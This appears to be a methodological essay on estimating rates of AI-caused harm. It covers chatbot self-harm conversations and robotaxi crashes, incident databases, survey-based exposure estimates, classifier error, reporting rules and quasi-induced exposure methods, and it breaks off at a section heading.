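The OECD's automated monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models identify events in which AI caused harm (incidents) or could have (hazards), then use three articles per event to fill in details such as who was affected. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of these events. An article that appears more than four days after the event is likely to become a separate entry. This is a serious problem for chatbot suicides, because the lawsuit may come a year after the death.

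Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents in the monitor and 1,460 in the AI Incident Database, but a larger database doesn't necessarily contain more cases of a particular harm. When they searched the monitor for US chatbot users who harmed themselves or were encouraged to, 77 entries from 2025 matched. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for the same year, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three described wider patterns. They estimated that the 12 entries together represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 harms, almost all of them from two of the pattern entries.

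Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that a harm must pass through to enter a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and pass the record on to a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The losses multiply across these six steps. Suppose each step lets through 90% of one group's harms and 70% of another's (made-up figures). The database would then record 53% of the first group's harms and 12% of the second's, so if both groups suffered equal harm, the first would seem to suffer 4.5 times as much. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is likely to be recorded, but slow harm to someone whom reporters never hear from probably isn't.

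Group labels are patchy as well. The AI Incident Database's tags for harmed parties range from a newspaper to the family of a named victim, so Richards and colleagues had to devise their own categories and sort the incidents by hand. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did something similar for under-18s, assembling 1,331 incidents: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. This collection is useful for learning what kinds of harm reach the news, but less useful as the numerator of a harm rate, because it includes cases with only a credible risk of harm and because an incident may involve one child or an entire school.

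These totals don't show the overlap either, since Jiao and colleagues removed duplicates and credited each incident to one source. Overlap counts would be easy to publish, but they could mislead. In the self-harm search, suppose that all three individual cases in the OECD monitor were also among the six in the AI Incident Database. The Chapman formula would then give an estimate of (7 × 4 ÷ 4) − 1 = 6 cases, implying that the databases had missed none, when the overlap would be due to their use of the same newspapers.

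A death that never reached the news cannot appear in either database, so capture-recapture could at best estimate how many cases the news reported. Positive dependence would make even that estimate too low, since a story that runs in fifty papers is likely to get into both databases and a story in one local paper may get into neither. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) found 115 duplicates among 602 records of failures by AI agents (systems that act through software tools), and warns that duplicates from overlapping sources cannot show how many events went undisclosed.

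Matching records would add an error in the opposite direction. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used a language model to merge all three databases into 9,001 incidents. They told it to keep records separate when unsure, because a wrong merge erases an incident. That rule is sensible for a catalogue, but in capture-recapture every missed match inflates the estimate, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel.

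So two news databases can't serve as the two lists. A better pair would record the same harms by different routes. In Bamako, the capital of Mali, *Mortality and Morbidity of Urban Road Traffic Crashes in Africa* matched 1,432 crash victims from police registers with 3,587 from health facilities and found 603 on both lists. The Chapman formula gives a total of about 8,500 victims over four months, nearly twice the 4,416 on the two lists combined. For robotaxis, an analyst could match operators' crash reports with hospital trauma records, where staff are more likely to note that a patient uses a wheelchair. Serious injuries would be more likely to appear in both, so the analyst should estimate severe and minor injuries separately.

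When there are very few crashes, investigating each one is better than estimating. Waymo, for example, had seven injury crashes involving pedestrians, and someone with access to the crash narratives and police files could find out whether any of the injured pedestrians used a wheelchair.

### A search through psychiatric records

Health records can reveal harms that never reach the news. In a study published in 2026, researchers at Aarhus University searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each in 10.7 million notes, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of them then read these notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

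Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also included 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to learn about their illness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

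Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives about 7 in 10,000, which is not the rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients because the denominator includes an unknown number who never used one. The numerator includes only harms that came up in conversation and that a clinician recorded using one of the search terms. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and the search would miss a note that mentioned only "AI" or a rival product. Dividing instead by the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot gives 30%, which is also unreliable because clinicians are more likely to mention a chatbot when it seems to be causing trouble.

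The 38 recorded cases are consistent with very different rates of harm, as two invented scenarios show. If 80% of the patients used chatbots and the notes recorded every harm, about 0.09% of users were harmed. If only 20% used them and the notes recorded one harm in twenty, the rate is 7%, about 80 times as high.

The count of 38 isn't a firm lower limit either. The notes are compatible with harm, but they can't show that a patient would have been better off without the chatbot, and someone who is already becoming delusional may start using chatbots more. A careful description would be "38 recorded cases of possible harm".

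The study found possible harm in 38 of about 54,000 patients, but the OECD monitor logged it as a single incident, titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The monitor's summary mentions the 54,000 patients but omits the 38, so someone counting entries would get one, and someone skimming the summary might get 54,000.

Researchers could get closer to a harm rate by asking a random sample of the patients whose notes were searched about their chatbot use and any harm from it. They could then estimate how many patients use chatbots and what fraction of the harms appear in the notes.

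### When the records leave out the group

When harms are recorded but group membership is not, analysts often predict membership from proxies, which are other recorded characteristics related to it. American researchers commonly estimate race from surname and address. Census tables show what share of people with a given surname belong to each group, and how each group is spread across neighbourhoods. Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A, and that a neighbourhood is home to 0.1% of all members of A and 0.4% of everyone else. The odds that a resident with that surname belongs to A are 0.6 × 0.1 to 0.4 × 0.4, a probability of 27%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group.

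A chatbot company can train a model to predict whether a user is a teenager from topics, writing style and hours of use, but there is no comparable proxy for wheelchair use. In this hypothetical example, the company has used such a model to score a million conversations about self-harm, and a separate sample of users with verified ages shows how many teenagers to expect at each score.

| Predicted age | Conversations | Share by teenagers | Bad replies |
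|---|---|---|---|
| Probably a teenager | 100,000 | 80% | 2,000 (2%) |
| Probably an adult | 900,000 | 10% | 9,000 (1%) |

The simplest method, thresholding, counts a user as a teenager if their probability of being one exceeds some cutoff, here 50%. The rate of bad replies is then 2% for teenagers and 1% for adults. But thresholding counts 90,000 of the 170,000 conversations with teenagers as adult conversations, because they are in the second row. The teenagers it counts correctly are the ones who write most like teenagers, and they may get worse replies than other teenagers.

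In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analysed this bias and tested it on mortgage applications that recorded the applicant's race, using location as the proxy. Thresholding generally exaggerated the racial gap in approvals, and the size of the error depended heavily on the cutoff. One reason is that people in areas where nearly everyone is white also tend to be richer, so comparing them with people in other areas mixes the effects of race and wealth.

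They proposed weighting each record by its probability instead of forcing it into one group. In the example, 80% of the bad replies in the first row and 10% of those in the second go to teenagers, which makes 2,500 bad replies in 170,000 conversations, or 1.5%. Chen and colleagues showed that the error in this estimate has a simple form:

weighted rate − true rate = −(average covariance between harm and membership at a given proxy value) ÷ (group's share of all records)

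The weighted rate is correct if teenagers and adults with the same score get bad replies equally often, because the covariance is then zero. If teenagers get them more often than adults with the same score, the covariance is positive and weighting understates teenagers' risk. In the mortgage data, weighting tended to understate the gap. For a vulnerable group, understatement is the more worrying error because it hides a disparity.

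What can the data establish without assuming anything about the covariance? Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, studied exactly this situation. One dataset contains outcomes and proxies, another contains proxies and group membership, and none contains outcomes and membership together. They proved that the disparity is then generally unidentifiable, however large the datasets are, and showed how to calculate the tightest possible bounds on it. For a single proxy value, if a share *p* of records belongs to the group and a share *y* involves harm, the share that is both lies between

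max(0, *p* + *y* − 1) and min(*p*, *y*)

In the first row of the example, *p* is 80% and *y* is 2%, so anywhere from none to all of the 2,000 bad replies could have gone to teenagers. The second row is no more informative. The next table compares the resulting estimates.

| Method | Teenagers' rate | Adults' rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding at 50% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| Weighting | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.4 |
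| Bounds without further assumptions | 0 to 6.5% | 0 to 1.3% | Any value |
| Bounds if teenagers' rate is 1 to 3 times that of adults with the same score | 1.5 to 2.4% | 0.8 to 1.0% | 1.4 to 2.9 |

These bounds are most useful for common outcomes such as loan approvals. They are nearly always too wide for rare harms, because the lower bound exceeds zero only if the chance of misclassification is smaller than the harm rate. If 2% of replies are bad, more than 98% of the conversations in a table row would have to come from teenagers for the lower bound to exceed zero. The range in the last row is much narrower only because it adds an assumption about how much worse teenagers can fare, which the analyst has to defend with other evidence. The thresholding estimate of 2.0 lies inside that range, so in this example it could be too high or too low.

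Using a robotaxi's perception system to identify wheelchair users may undercount the crashes that involve them. The system may label some pedestrians as wheelchair users, but if it fails to recognise a wheelchair, the car may be more likely to hit the person using it and less likely to label the crash correctly.

Analysts can test a method for recovering missing labels by hiding some that they already know. *Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026) does this for collisions with animals, which police often fail to code. Its model estimates the true share of wildlife crashes from other features of the crash records, then subtracts the coded share to estimate how many codes are missing. The test relabels a quarter, half or three quarters of the confirmed wildlife crashes as ordinary ones and compares the model's estimate with the known gap. A similar test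 would work for wheelchair codes, but a method that passed could still fail on real records, since police may omit the code mostly in certain kinds of crash, such as those where the victim left before police arrived.

Finding the true labels for a random sample of the harms is often better. In the chatbot example, suppose the company verified the ages of 200 users chosen at random from the 11,000 conversations with bad replies, and 80 were teenagers. The teenagers' share would be an estimated 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 33% to 47%, or about 3,700 to 5,200 bad replies. The 200 checks would narrow the range for the numerator far more than the bounds did. This method needs no assumption about the age model, but it does assume that users who refuse to verify their age don't differ much from those who agree.

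## Building a denominator from surveys and company disclosures

A corrected count of harms becomes a harm rate only once there is an exposure to divide it by. When no operator publishes the exposure, an analyst can build it by multiplying figures that other people have published:

exposure = population × share who use the system × frequency of use × share of use in the risky situation

The population might come from a census, the next two factors from surveys and the last from a company announcement. Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors, so each factor needs a range as well as a best guess.

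### How often American teenagers talk to chatbots about suicide

The chatbot question from earlier concerns conversations in which a US user aged 13 to 17 seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The first factor is the number of Americans of that age. AJMC (2026) estimated that about 8.2 million young Americans, or 19.2% of their age group, had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The estimate came from a survey of people aged 12 to 21, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Dividing 8.2 million by 19.2% gives about 43 million Americans in that age range. Ages 13 to 17 cover five of the ten years, or about half the group, which gives 21 to 22 million teenagers.

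The next factor is the share who use chatbots. Faverio and Sidoti (2025), in *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025*, found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used them in autumn 2025. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports a more recent survey of 5,500 students aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health group, which found that 90% used them. Use has probably grown, but the two surveys also sampled different people.

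Faverio and Sidoti found that about three in ten teenagers used chatbots daily, nearly half of those who used them at all. The average user was therefore active in about 25 weeks of the year if the other users hardly ever opened a chatbot, and in all 52 if they used one every week.

The last factor is the hardest to find. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This estimate covers users of all ages worldwide, and the share among teenagers could be very different, so the table uses a range based on judgement, from a third of that share to three times it.

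| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 13 to 17 | 21 million | 21.5 million | 22 million |
| Share who use chatbots | 64% | 76% | 90% |
| Weeks of use per user, per year | 25 | 36 | 52 |
| Share of those weeks with a conversation about suicide | 0.05% | 0.15% | 0.45% |
| Product | 170,000 | 880,000 | 4.6 million |

Multiplying all the low values and all the high values gives a 27-fold range, but the truth would lie at either end only if all four guesses were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range is narrower. Each middle value is a geometric mean, so a guess's low and high values differ from it by the same factor. The factors for the four guesses are 1.02, 1.19, 1.44 and 3. To combine them, the analyst squares the logarithm of each factor, adds up the squares, takes the square root of the sum and exponentiates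 it. This gives a combined factor of 3.2, or a range of about 270,000 to 2.8 million.

The last factor contributes nearly 90% of the summed squares. Knowing the other three perfectly would narrow the combined factor only from 3.2 to 3.0. A survey or disclosure about what distressed teenagers do with chatbots would therefore improve the estimate much more than another survey of how many teenagers use them.

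The product counts weeks in which a teenager has at least one such conversation, so it equals the number of conversations only if nobody has more than one in a week. OpenAI's figure fits the calculation because it is a share of each week's active users. A share averaged over all users would give too low a count if the heaviest users are also the most distressed. Suppose half of 1,000 users are active for 10 weeks a year and talk about suicide in 0.05% of them, while the other half are active for 50 weeks and do so in 0.25%. Multiplying the averages (30 weeks and 0.15%) gives 45 such weeks a year, but the true number is 65.

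#### What surveys say about distress

Several surveys have asked young people about chatbots and mental health, and their results are far apart:

- Nearly 3% of adolescents in an English survey had turned to chatbots for mental health support, with markedly higher use among marginalised and vulnerable young people (Sandle, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*).
- 12% of American teenagers had used them for emotional support or advice, as McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *How Teens Use and View AI*, found.
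- 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked them for mental health advice in late 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier.
- Nearly two thirds of the students in the JED survey used them both for schoolwork and either as companions or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed.

Sampling error explains little of this. McClain and colleagues give a margin of 3.3 percentage points for their full survey, and for a share near 12% it is closer to 2. The wording of the questions matters much more, since being stressed before a chemistry test is very different from needing mental health support. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey in which 35% of American adults under 50 used AI tools for mental health support every week, nearly twice the share of young people who had ever asked for such advice in the survey RAND describes.

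The surveys also give little information about frequency. Of the young people who had asked for mental health advice, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily. Depending on how one converts those answers into numbers, the average is between 17 and 65 conversations a year, and the near-daily users account for between a third and 70% of the total. But the sample of 1,009 included roughly 194 users, of whom only about 11 were near-daily, so an estimate of total exposure would depend heavily on those 11 people's answers. Five implausibly long walks similarly distorted the mileage data that Raifman and Choma used.

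Pew's survey, the source of both the 64% and the 12%, misses some of the most vulnerable teenagers, including many who are in care or homeless, because it recruited teenagers through their parents and covers only those who live with them. Asking the parents instead would be worse, because only about half said their teenager used chatbots.

Parikh and colleagues propose measuring five aspects of a person's exposure to AI: what access they have, which tools they use, how intensively they use them, for what purpose, and how much they depend on them. For this estimate, the survey would have to ask about purpose and intensity together, for example on how many of the past seven days someone had talked to a chatbot about hurting themselves.

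### From 0.15% of users to 12 million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate for US users of all ages from company figures instead. They looked for a direct count of conversations about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, found none, and combined partial sources:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. They interpolated the months in between.
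2. About 18% of users were in the United States, or 25 million at the start and 153 million at the end.
3. ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to a little over 60%. Dividing by it gave 34 million weekly US users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
4. OpenAI's 0.15% of those users makes about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
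5. Adding up the months gave roughly 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
6. For harm, they multiplied each month's conversations by the share of undesired responses from ChatGPT's default model in OpenAI's tests. They took this to be 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The totals were 2.4 million bad conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

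The 243 million in step 3 looks too high for a count of people. A 2026 Pew survey found that around half of American adults use chatbots, as cited in *AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report by a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. That is about 130 million adults, and the 64% of teenagers who use them bring the total to about 144 million. One likely reason for the gap is that dividing by traffic share double-counts anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini.

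Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% from OpenAI's October 2025 disclosure to both years, so the tripling of exposure reflects only growth in the number of users. If chatbot users in early 2024 were less often in distress than those who joined later, exposure more than tripled. OpenAI's figure also misses many people who seek support over suicidal thoughts, because it counts only explicit signs of planning or intent.

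### How "Mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%

Mengesha and colleagues classify each risk by whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling. A risk is "Mitigating" if exposure is rising and the harm rate is falling, "Escalating" if both are rising, "Concentrating" if exposure is falling and the harm rate is rising, and "Receding" if both are falling. They label cases too uncertain to place "Unclassifiable".

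To allow for uncertainty, they give each estimate a factor *u*. They assume the true value follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), with a 95% chance of lying between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. They use a factor of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, which they describe as rough estimates. The 95% ranges for 2024 are then 1.2 to 4.8 million conversations for harm and 2.7 to 6 million for exposure.

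A computer repeatedly draws values for harm and exposure in each of the two years. For each draw, it calculates the trends in exposure and the harm rate, treating changes of less than about 5% as flat. With these inputs, exposure rises in almost every draw. The harm rate falls in about 82% of draws, rises in about 14% and stays flat in the rest.

The published weight is lower than 82% because Mengesha and colleagues first subtract the share of draws in which the rate rises from the share in which it falls, which leaves about 69%, and then divide this between Mitigating and Escalating in proportion to the original shares. They assign the remainder to Unclassifiable. The published weights are 58.6% for Mitigating, 9.8% for Escalating and 31.6% for Unclassifiable. The 58.6% is deliberately cautious, and reading it as the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation understates what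 the model implies.

### What the falling harm rate depends on

Because step 6 calculates harm from exposure, the number of users cancels out of the harm rate:

harm rate = sum of (monthly conversations × undesired share) ÷ sum of monthly conversations

If the true prevalence were 0.5% instead of 0.15%, exposure and harm would both be more than three times as high, so the rate would still be 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. User numbers affect the rate only by giving months with more users more weight in the average.

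This makes it wrong to draw harm and exposure independently. Doing so gives more bad conversations than total conversations in about 11% of the draws for 2024. It is better to draw exposure and the undesired share, then multiply them to get harm. If the factor of 2 for harm already includes the 1.5 for exposure, the undesired share has a factor of about 1.75. With this method, the weight on Mitigating rises to 80% (second row of the table below), because errors in the user numbers no longer obscure the trend in the rate.

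| Calculation | Mitigating | Escalating | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published, with independent draws | 59% | 10% | 32% |
| Harm drawn as exposure × undesired share | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| The same, with a smaller improvement since GPT-4o | 19% | 10% | 71% |

The third row changes the 60% figure for the older model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI didn't state in the text of its announcement. Mengesha and colleagues note that the company gave some results only as charts or relative changes. A fall from 60% to 8% would be an 87% reduction, but clinicians who compared 630 responses found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated tests put undesired responses at 23% for the August version of GPT-5 and 9% for the October version. Combining these relative changes with the monthly user numbers gives a fall in the harm rate of about 14%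 between 2024 and 2025, instead of 44%. This alternative estimate is rough because it mixes two different tests, but it changes the classification from a fairly confident "Mitigating" to "Unclassifiable".

The levels are even less reliable than the trend. Because its test conversations are deliberately hard, OpenAI warned that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The relative improvement may carry over better. Between the August and October versions, undesired responses fell by 61% in the automated test, and OpenAI estimates a 65% reduction in real use. (The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of responses, so "undesired" itself has blurry edges.)

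Annual totals also hide a reversal within 2025. Based on the published inputs, bad conversations fell from about 148,000 a week in July 2025 to 29,000 in December, because the assumed share dropped from 60% to 8%. Harm was higher in 2025 than in 2024 but was falling steeply by the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a change of direction within a period.

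#### Why the estimate does not extend to teenagers

OpenAI didn't publish an age breakdown of the 0.15% figure or of its test results. The exposure calculated above, 270,000 to 2.8 million conversations, gives some idea of how many teenagers might be affected, but not of their harm rate. That rate depends on how chatbots respond to teenagers, who may write differently from other users and may use different products. For example, OpenAI's tests don't cover Character.ai, a platform for talking to invented characters. Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of teenagers in households earning under $75,000 used it, compared with 7% in richer households.

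Applying undesired shares of 8% to 60% to the teenage exposure gives between 22,000 and 1.7 million bad conversations a year, a 78-fold range. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range exceeds a factor of 100. A test made of hard cases probably overstates the share in ordinary conversations, so the low end should be lower still. That would take the range past the limit, so the right choice for teenagers is to give no estimate.

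An independent estimate of harm would require clinicians to rate a random sample of real conversations from users whose ages had been verified. Errors in that sample would be unrelated to errors in the traffic figures, and the ratings would give an actual harm rate for the group.

### How false alarms inflate a rare condition

All of these calculations depend on OpenAI's prevalence figures being accurate. The company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Wired's *OpenAI Says Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users May Show Signs* (2025) calculated that this is 560,000 people a week, based on 800 million weekly users. But nobody read all of those users' conversations, and when a company uses a classifier (a program that sorts conversations into categories) to find rare cases, even a tiny error rate can produce more false alarms than real cases.

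Two numbers describe such a classifier. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. The false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Then

measured prevalence = true prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − true prevalence) × false positive rate

Suppose 700 of a million users (0.07%) really are in a psychotic or manic state, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90%. It would flag 630 of them. The number of false alarms depends on its specificity, as these hypothetical figures show.

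| Specificity | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Measured prevalence | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 1.06% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 0.16% | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 0.07% | 86% |

Here, a specificity of 99% makes the condition look 15 times as common as it is, though it would be excellent for most purposes. In the last row, the measured figure is almost right, partly because the 100 false alarms make up for the 70 missed cases.

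The formula also works in reverse:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

If 0.07% is the raw share of users flagged, the true prevalence could be 0.14% (with no false alarms and half of the real cases missed), 0.025% (with a false positive rate of 0.05% and a sensitivity of 80%) or zero (with a false positive rate of 0.07%). Among 800 million users, that range runs from zero to 1.1 million people. OpenAI didn't publish the sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected its figure for such errors. In a footnote, it acknowledged that detecting a useful share of unsafe conversations means tolerating some false positives. Its classifiers can also miss harmful content. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* attributes failures to block such content mostly to a classifier that underestimated its severity.

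Clinicians can estimate what share of flags are real by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. Finding the missed cases is much harder. In the example, 70 real cases remain among more than 998,000 users whom the classifier didn't flag, so reviewing 10,000 of them at random would turn up fewer than one on average. Reviewers would do better to oversample users whose scores fell just below the threshold, then weight the results to match the whole population.

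#### Errors in trends and in comparisons between groups

Mengesha and colleagues argue that the trend remains informative as long as the measurement stays consistent. The measured trend does show the right direction, but false alarms make the proportional change look smaller than it is. With a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90%, a doubling of true prevalence from 0.07% to 0.14% raises the measured figure by only 39%, because the number of false alarms barely changes.

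A comparison between groups can even rank them in the wrong order, because the classifier may be less accurate for one group. Teenagers often exaggerate, and a classifier trained mostly on adults might take a joke about dying of embarrassment literally. Suppose prevalence is 0.15% and sensitivity is 90% for both teenagers and adults, but the false positive rate is 0.2% for teenagers and 0.05% for adults. The measured rates would be 0.33% and 0.18%, so teenagers would appear to be in crisis 1.8 times as often. If the classifier instead missed teenage slang, teenagers would look safer than they are.

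Heavy use causes a similar distortion when a classifier judges each message separately. With a false positive rate of 0.001% per message, someone who sends 10 messages a week has a 0.01% chance of being falsely flagged that week, while someone who sends 100 has a 0.1% chance. A group that chats more will seem more distressed. To correct for this, a company would have to publish each group's error rates per user per week, as it does for prevalence, rather than per message.

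### What operators have to disclose

Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if operators had to publish how much their systems are used, but the rules on AI incidents focus mainly on counting incidents. The clearest example is the American crash-reporting order, which doesn't require companies to report mileage.

To calculate a crash rate for self-driving cars, Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the mileage from several sources. A trade association had estimated the industry's total driverless mileage at 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. To extend the total to December 2025, they took the roughly 170 million miles implied by Waymo's announcements and divided by Waymo's share of the industry, using the average of two available figures, 49% and 68%. This gave about 300 million miles in total, of which 187 million were driven in 2025.

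But the 68% is Waymo's share of crash reports. Using it as a share of mileage assumes that Waymo crashes as often per mile as its competitors, which is one of the things a crash rate should help to test. Using only the 49% figure, the 2025 rate would be 4.4 incidents per million miles, and using only the 68% figure it would be 7.5, compared with the published 5.4. Both are below the 2024 rate of 9.4, so the conclusion that the rate fell holds either way, but the size of the fall depends on which share is used.

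California has required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their test mileage and every disengagement, which is when the automated system hands over control or a human takes it. Lin and colleagues note that the state has since adopted wider safety reporting and has had different rules for testing and commercial service. Mileage and disengagement reports would not show how many children or wheelchair users the cars encountered.

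The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release, and a code of practice sets similar expectations for the most capable general-purpose models. Providers must collect and analyse relevant data, but Mengesha and colleagues found that neither text specifies how to analyse it. Providers report serious incidents to national authorities or the EU's AI Office, which have no duty to combine the reports or publish them. A provider could therefore meet the monitoring rules without ever publishing how many people use its system or how many of those users are minors.

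The American state laws on frontier AI are narrower still. California's covers only a handful of developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. New York's will do the same from 2027, and neither law requires public disclosure. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no jurisdiction outside the EU and these two states that required reports of AI incidents specifically.

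By the end of July 2026, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and ten of the bills passed contained provisions for minors, according to JCOTS. The commission still listed the lack of incident reporting and independent safety testing among the obstacles to learning about the risks, and it recommended that Virginia require more transparency. Most of the new laws aim to prevent dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking rather than to measure how often they occur.

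California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, comes closer to a denominator. As enacted in 2025, it requires operators to report each year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. But the count will depend on how readily each chatbot refers users, so a company that improves its detection will appear to have more users in crisis. The law also doesn't require operators to break the count down by age.

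None of the rules described here requires operators to publish exposure by age, disability or mental health. A useful rule for chatbots would require companies to publish, for each age band, the number of weekly users, the number flagged for suicidal thoughts, and the error rates of the classifier that flags them. Companies would have to estimate many users' ages, but they could publish the error rates of those estimates too. A similar rule for robotaxis would cover the number of encounters with pedestrians who use wheelchairs and the share of wheelchairs that the cars' detection system fails to recognise.

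## Inferring relative exposure from the incident records

Crash records contain information about who was on the road as well as who got hurt. When a driver runs a red light and hits another car, the other driver did nothing to cause the crash and was there more or less by chance. If 6% of these blameless drivers are over 75, drivers over 75 probably make up about 6% of the traffic. A method called quasi-induced exposure uses this idea to estimate each group's share of exposure without a survey or a company disclosure.

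### From Thorpe's formula to a ratio of shares

Thorpe published the first version in 1964, using Australian injury crashes. It didn't rely on police judgements of fault. Thorpe assumed instead that the drivers who cause collisions are the same mix of people as the drivers who crash alone. Half the drivers in two-car collisions caused them, so a group's share of all drivers in collisions (*T*) is the average of its share of single-car crashes (*S*) and its share of exposure (*E*):

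*T* = (*S* + *E*) ÷ 2, and therefore *E* = 2*T* − *S*

Jiang (2005), in *An Investigation of the Underlying Assumptions of Quasi-Induced Exposure*, explains how this can produce impossible estimates. Young drunk drivers are mostly out at night, when there are few other cars to hit. If they had 12% of single-car crashes but made up only 5% of drivers in collisions, their estimated share of exposure would be −2%. Kentucky crash data also contradict Thorpe's assumption. The ratio of a group's share of single-vehicle crashes to its share of multi-vehicle crashes was 1.21 for drivers under 25 and 0.31 for drivers over 75.

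In 1969 Carr, working with crashes in Ontario, replaced the assumption with the police's own view of who was at fault. An analyst using this version keeps only the two-vehicle crashes in which one driver was at fault and the other wasn't, then calculates

involvement ratio = group's share of at-fault drivers ÷ group's share of not-at-fault drivers

A ratio above 1 means that the group causes more crashes than its presence on the road would explain.

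Davis (1991), in *Method for Identifying Areas of High Crash Risk to Older Drivers*, supplied the probability model. Suppose older and younger drivers have exposures *E*ₒ and *E*ᵧ and cause crashes at rates *λ*ₒ and *λ*ᵧ. The odds that an at-fault driver is older are then *λ*ₒ*E*ₒ to *λ*ᵧ*E*ᵧ. If at-fault drivers hit others in proportion to their exposure, the odds that the victim is older are *E*ₒ to *E*ᵧ. Dividing the first odds by the second gives

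odds ratio = (*λ*ₒ*E*ₒ ÷ *λ*ᵧ*E*ᵧ) ÷ (*E*ₒ ÷ *E*ᵧ) = *λ*ₒ ÷ *λ*ᵧ

The exposures cancel, which leaves the rate ratio. The absolute rates stay unknown.

Here is a made-up example with 500 crashes in one town.

| | Over 75 | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| At fault | 60 | 440 |
| Not at fault | 30 | 470 |

The involvement ratio for drivers over 75 is 12% ÷ 6% = 2.0. The odds ratio is (60 × 470) ÷ (440 × 30) = 2.1, slightly higher because it compares them with everyone else instead of with all drivers. *Statistical methods to support induced exposure analyses of traffic accident data* (1993) shows how to attach a standard error to such an estimate. The usual formula applies to the logarithm of the odds ratio:

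standard error = √(1/60 + 1/440 + 1/30 + 1/470) ≈ 0.23

Multiplying and dividing the odds ratio by *e* to the power of 1.96 × 0.23, or about 1.6, gives a 95% interval of 1.4 to 3.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the count of blameless older drivers, which at 30 is the smallest in the table. With a tenth as many crashes (6, 44, 3 and 47), the interval would run from 0.5 to 9.1.

The US Federal Highway Administration's manual *Indirect Methods to Account for Exposure in Highway Safety Studies* (1996) analyzes 3,987 night-time crashes on Michigan interstates in 1988. Men caused 3,126 of them and were the blameless party in 2,837, while women caused 861 and were blameless in 1,150. The odds ratio is 1.47, with an interval of about 1.33 to 1.63, so men caused crashes at a rate almost 50% higher than women.

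The same data allow a partial check on whether the victims were a random sample. If they were, male and female offenders should have hit the same mix of people. They nearly did, as 71% of the men's victims and 70% of the women's were male. But this check would miss a group that is good at avoiding everyone's mistakes, because its members would be equally scarce among the men's victims and the women's.

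### Why older pedestrians in Spain die more often

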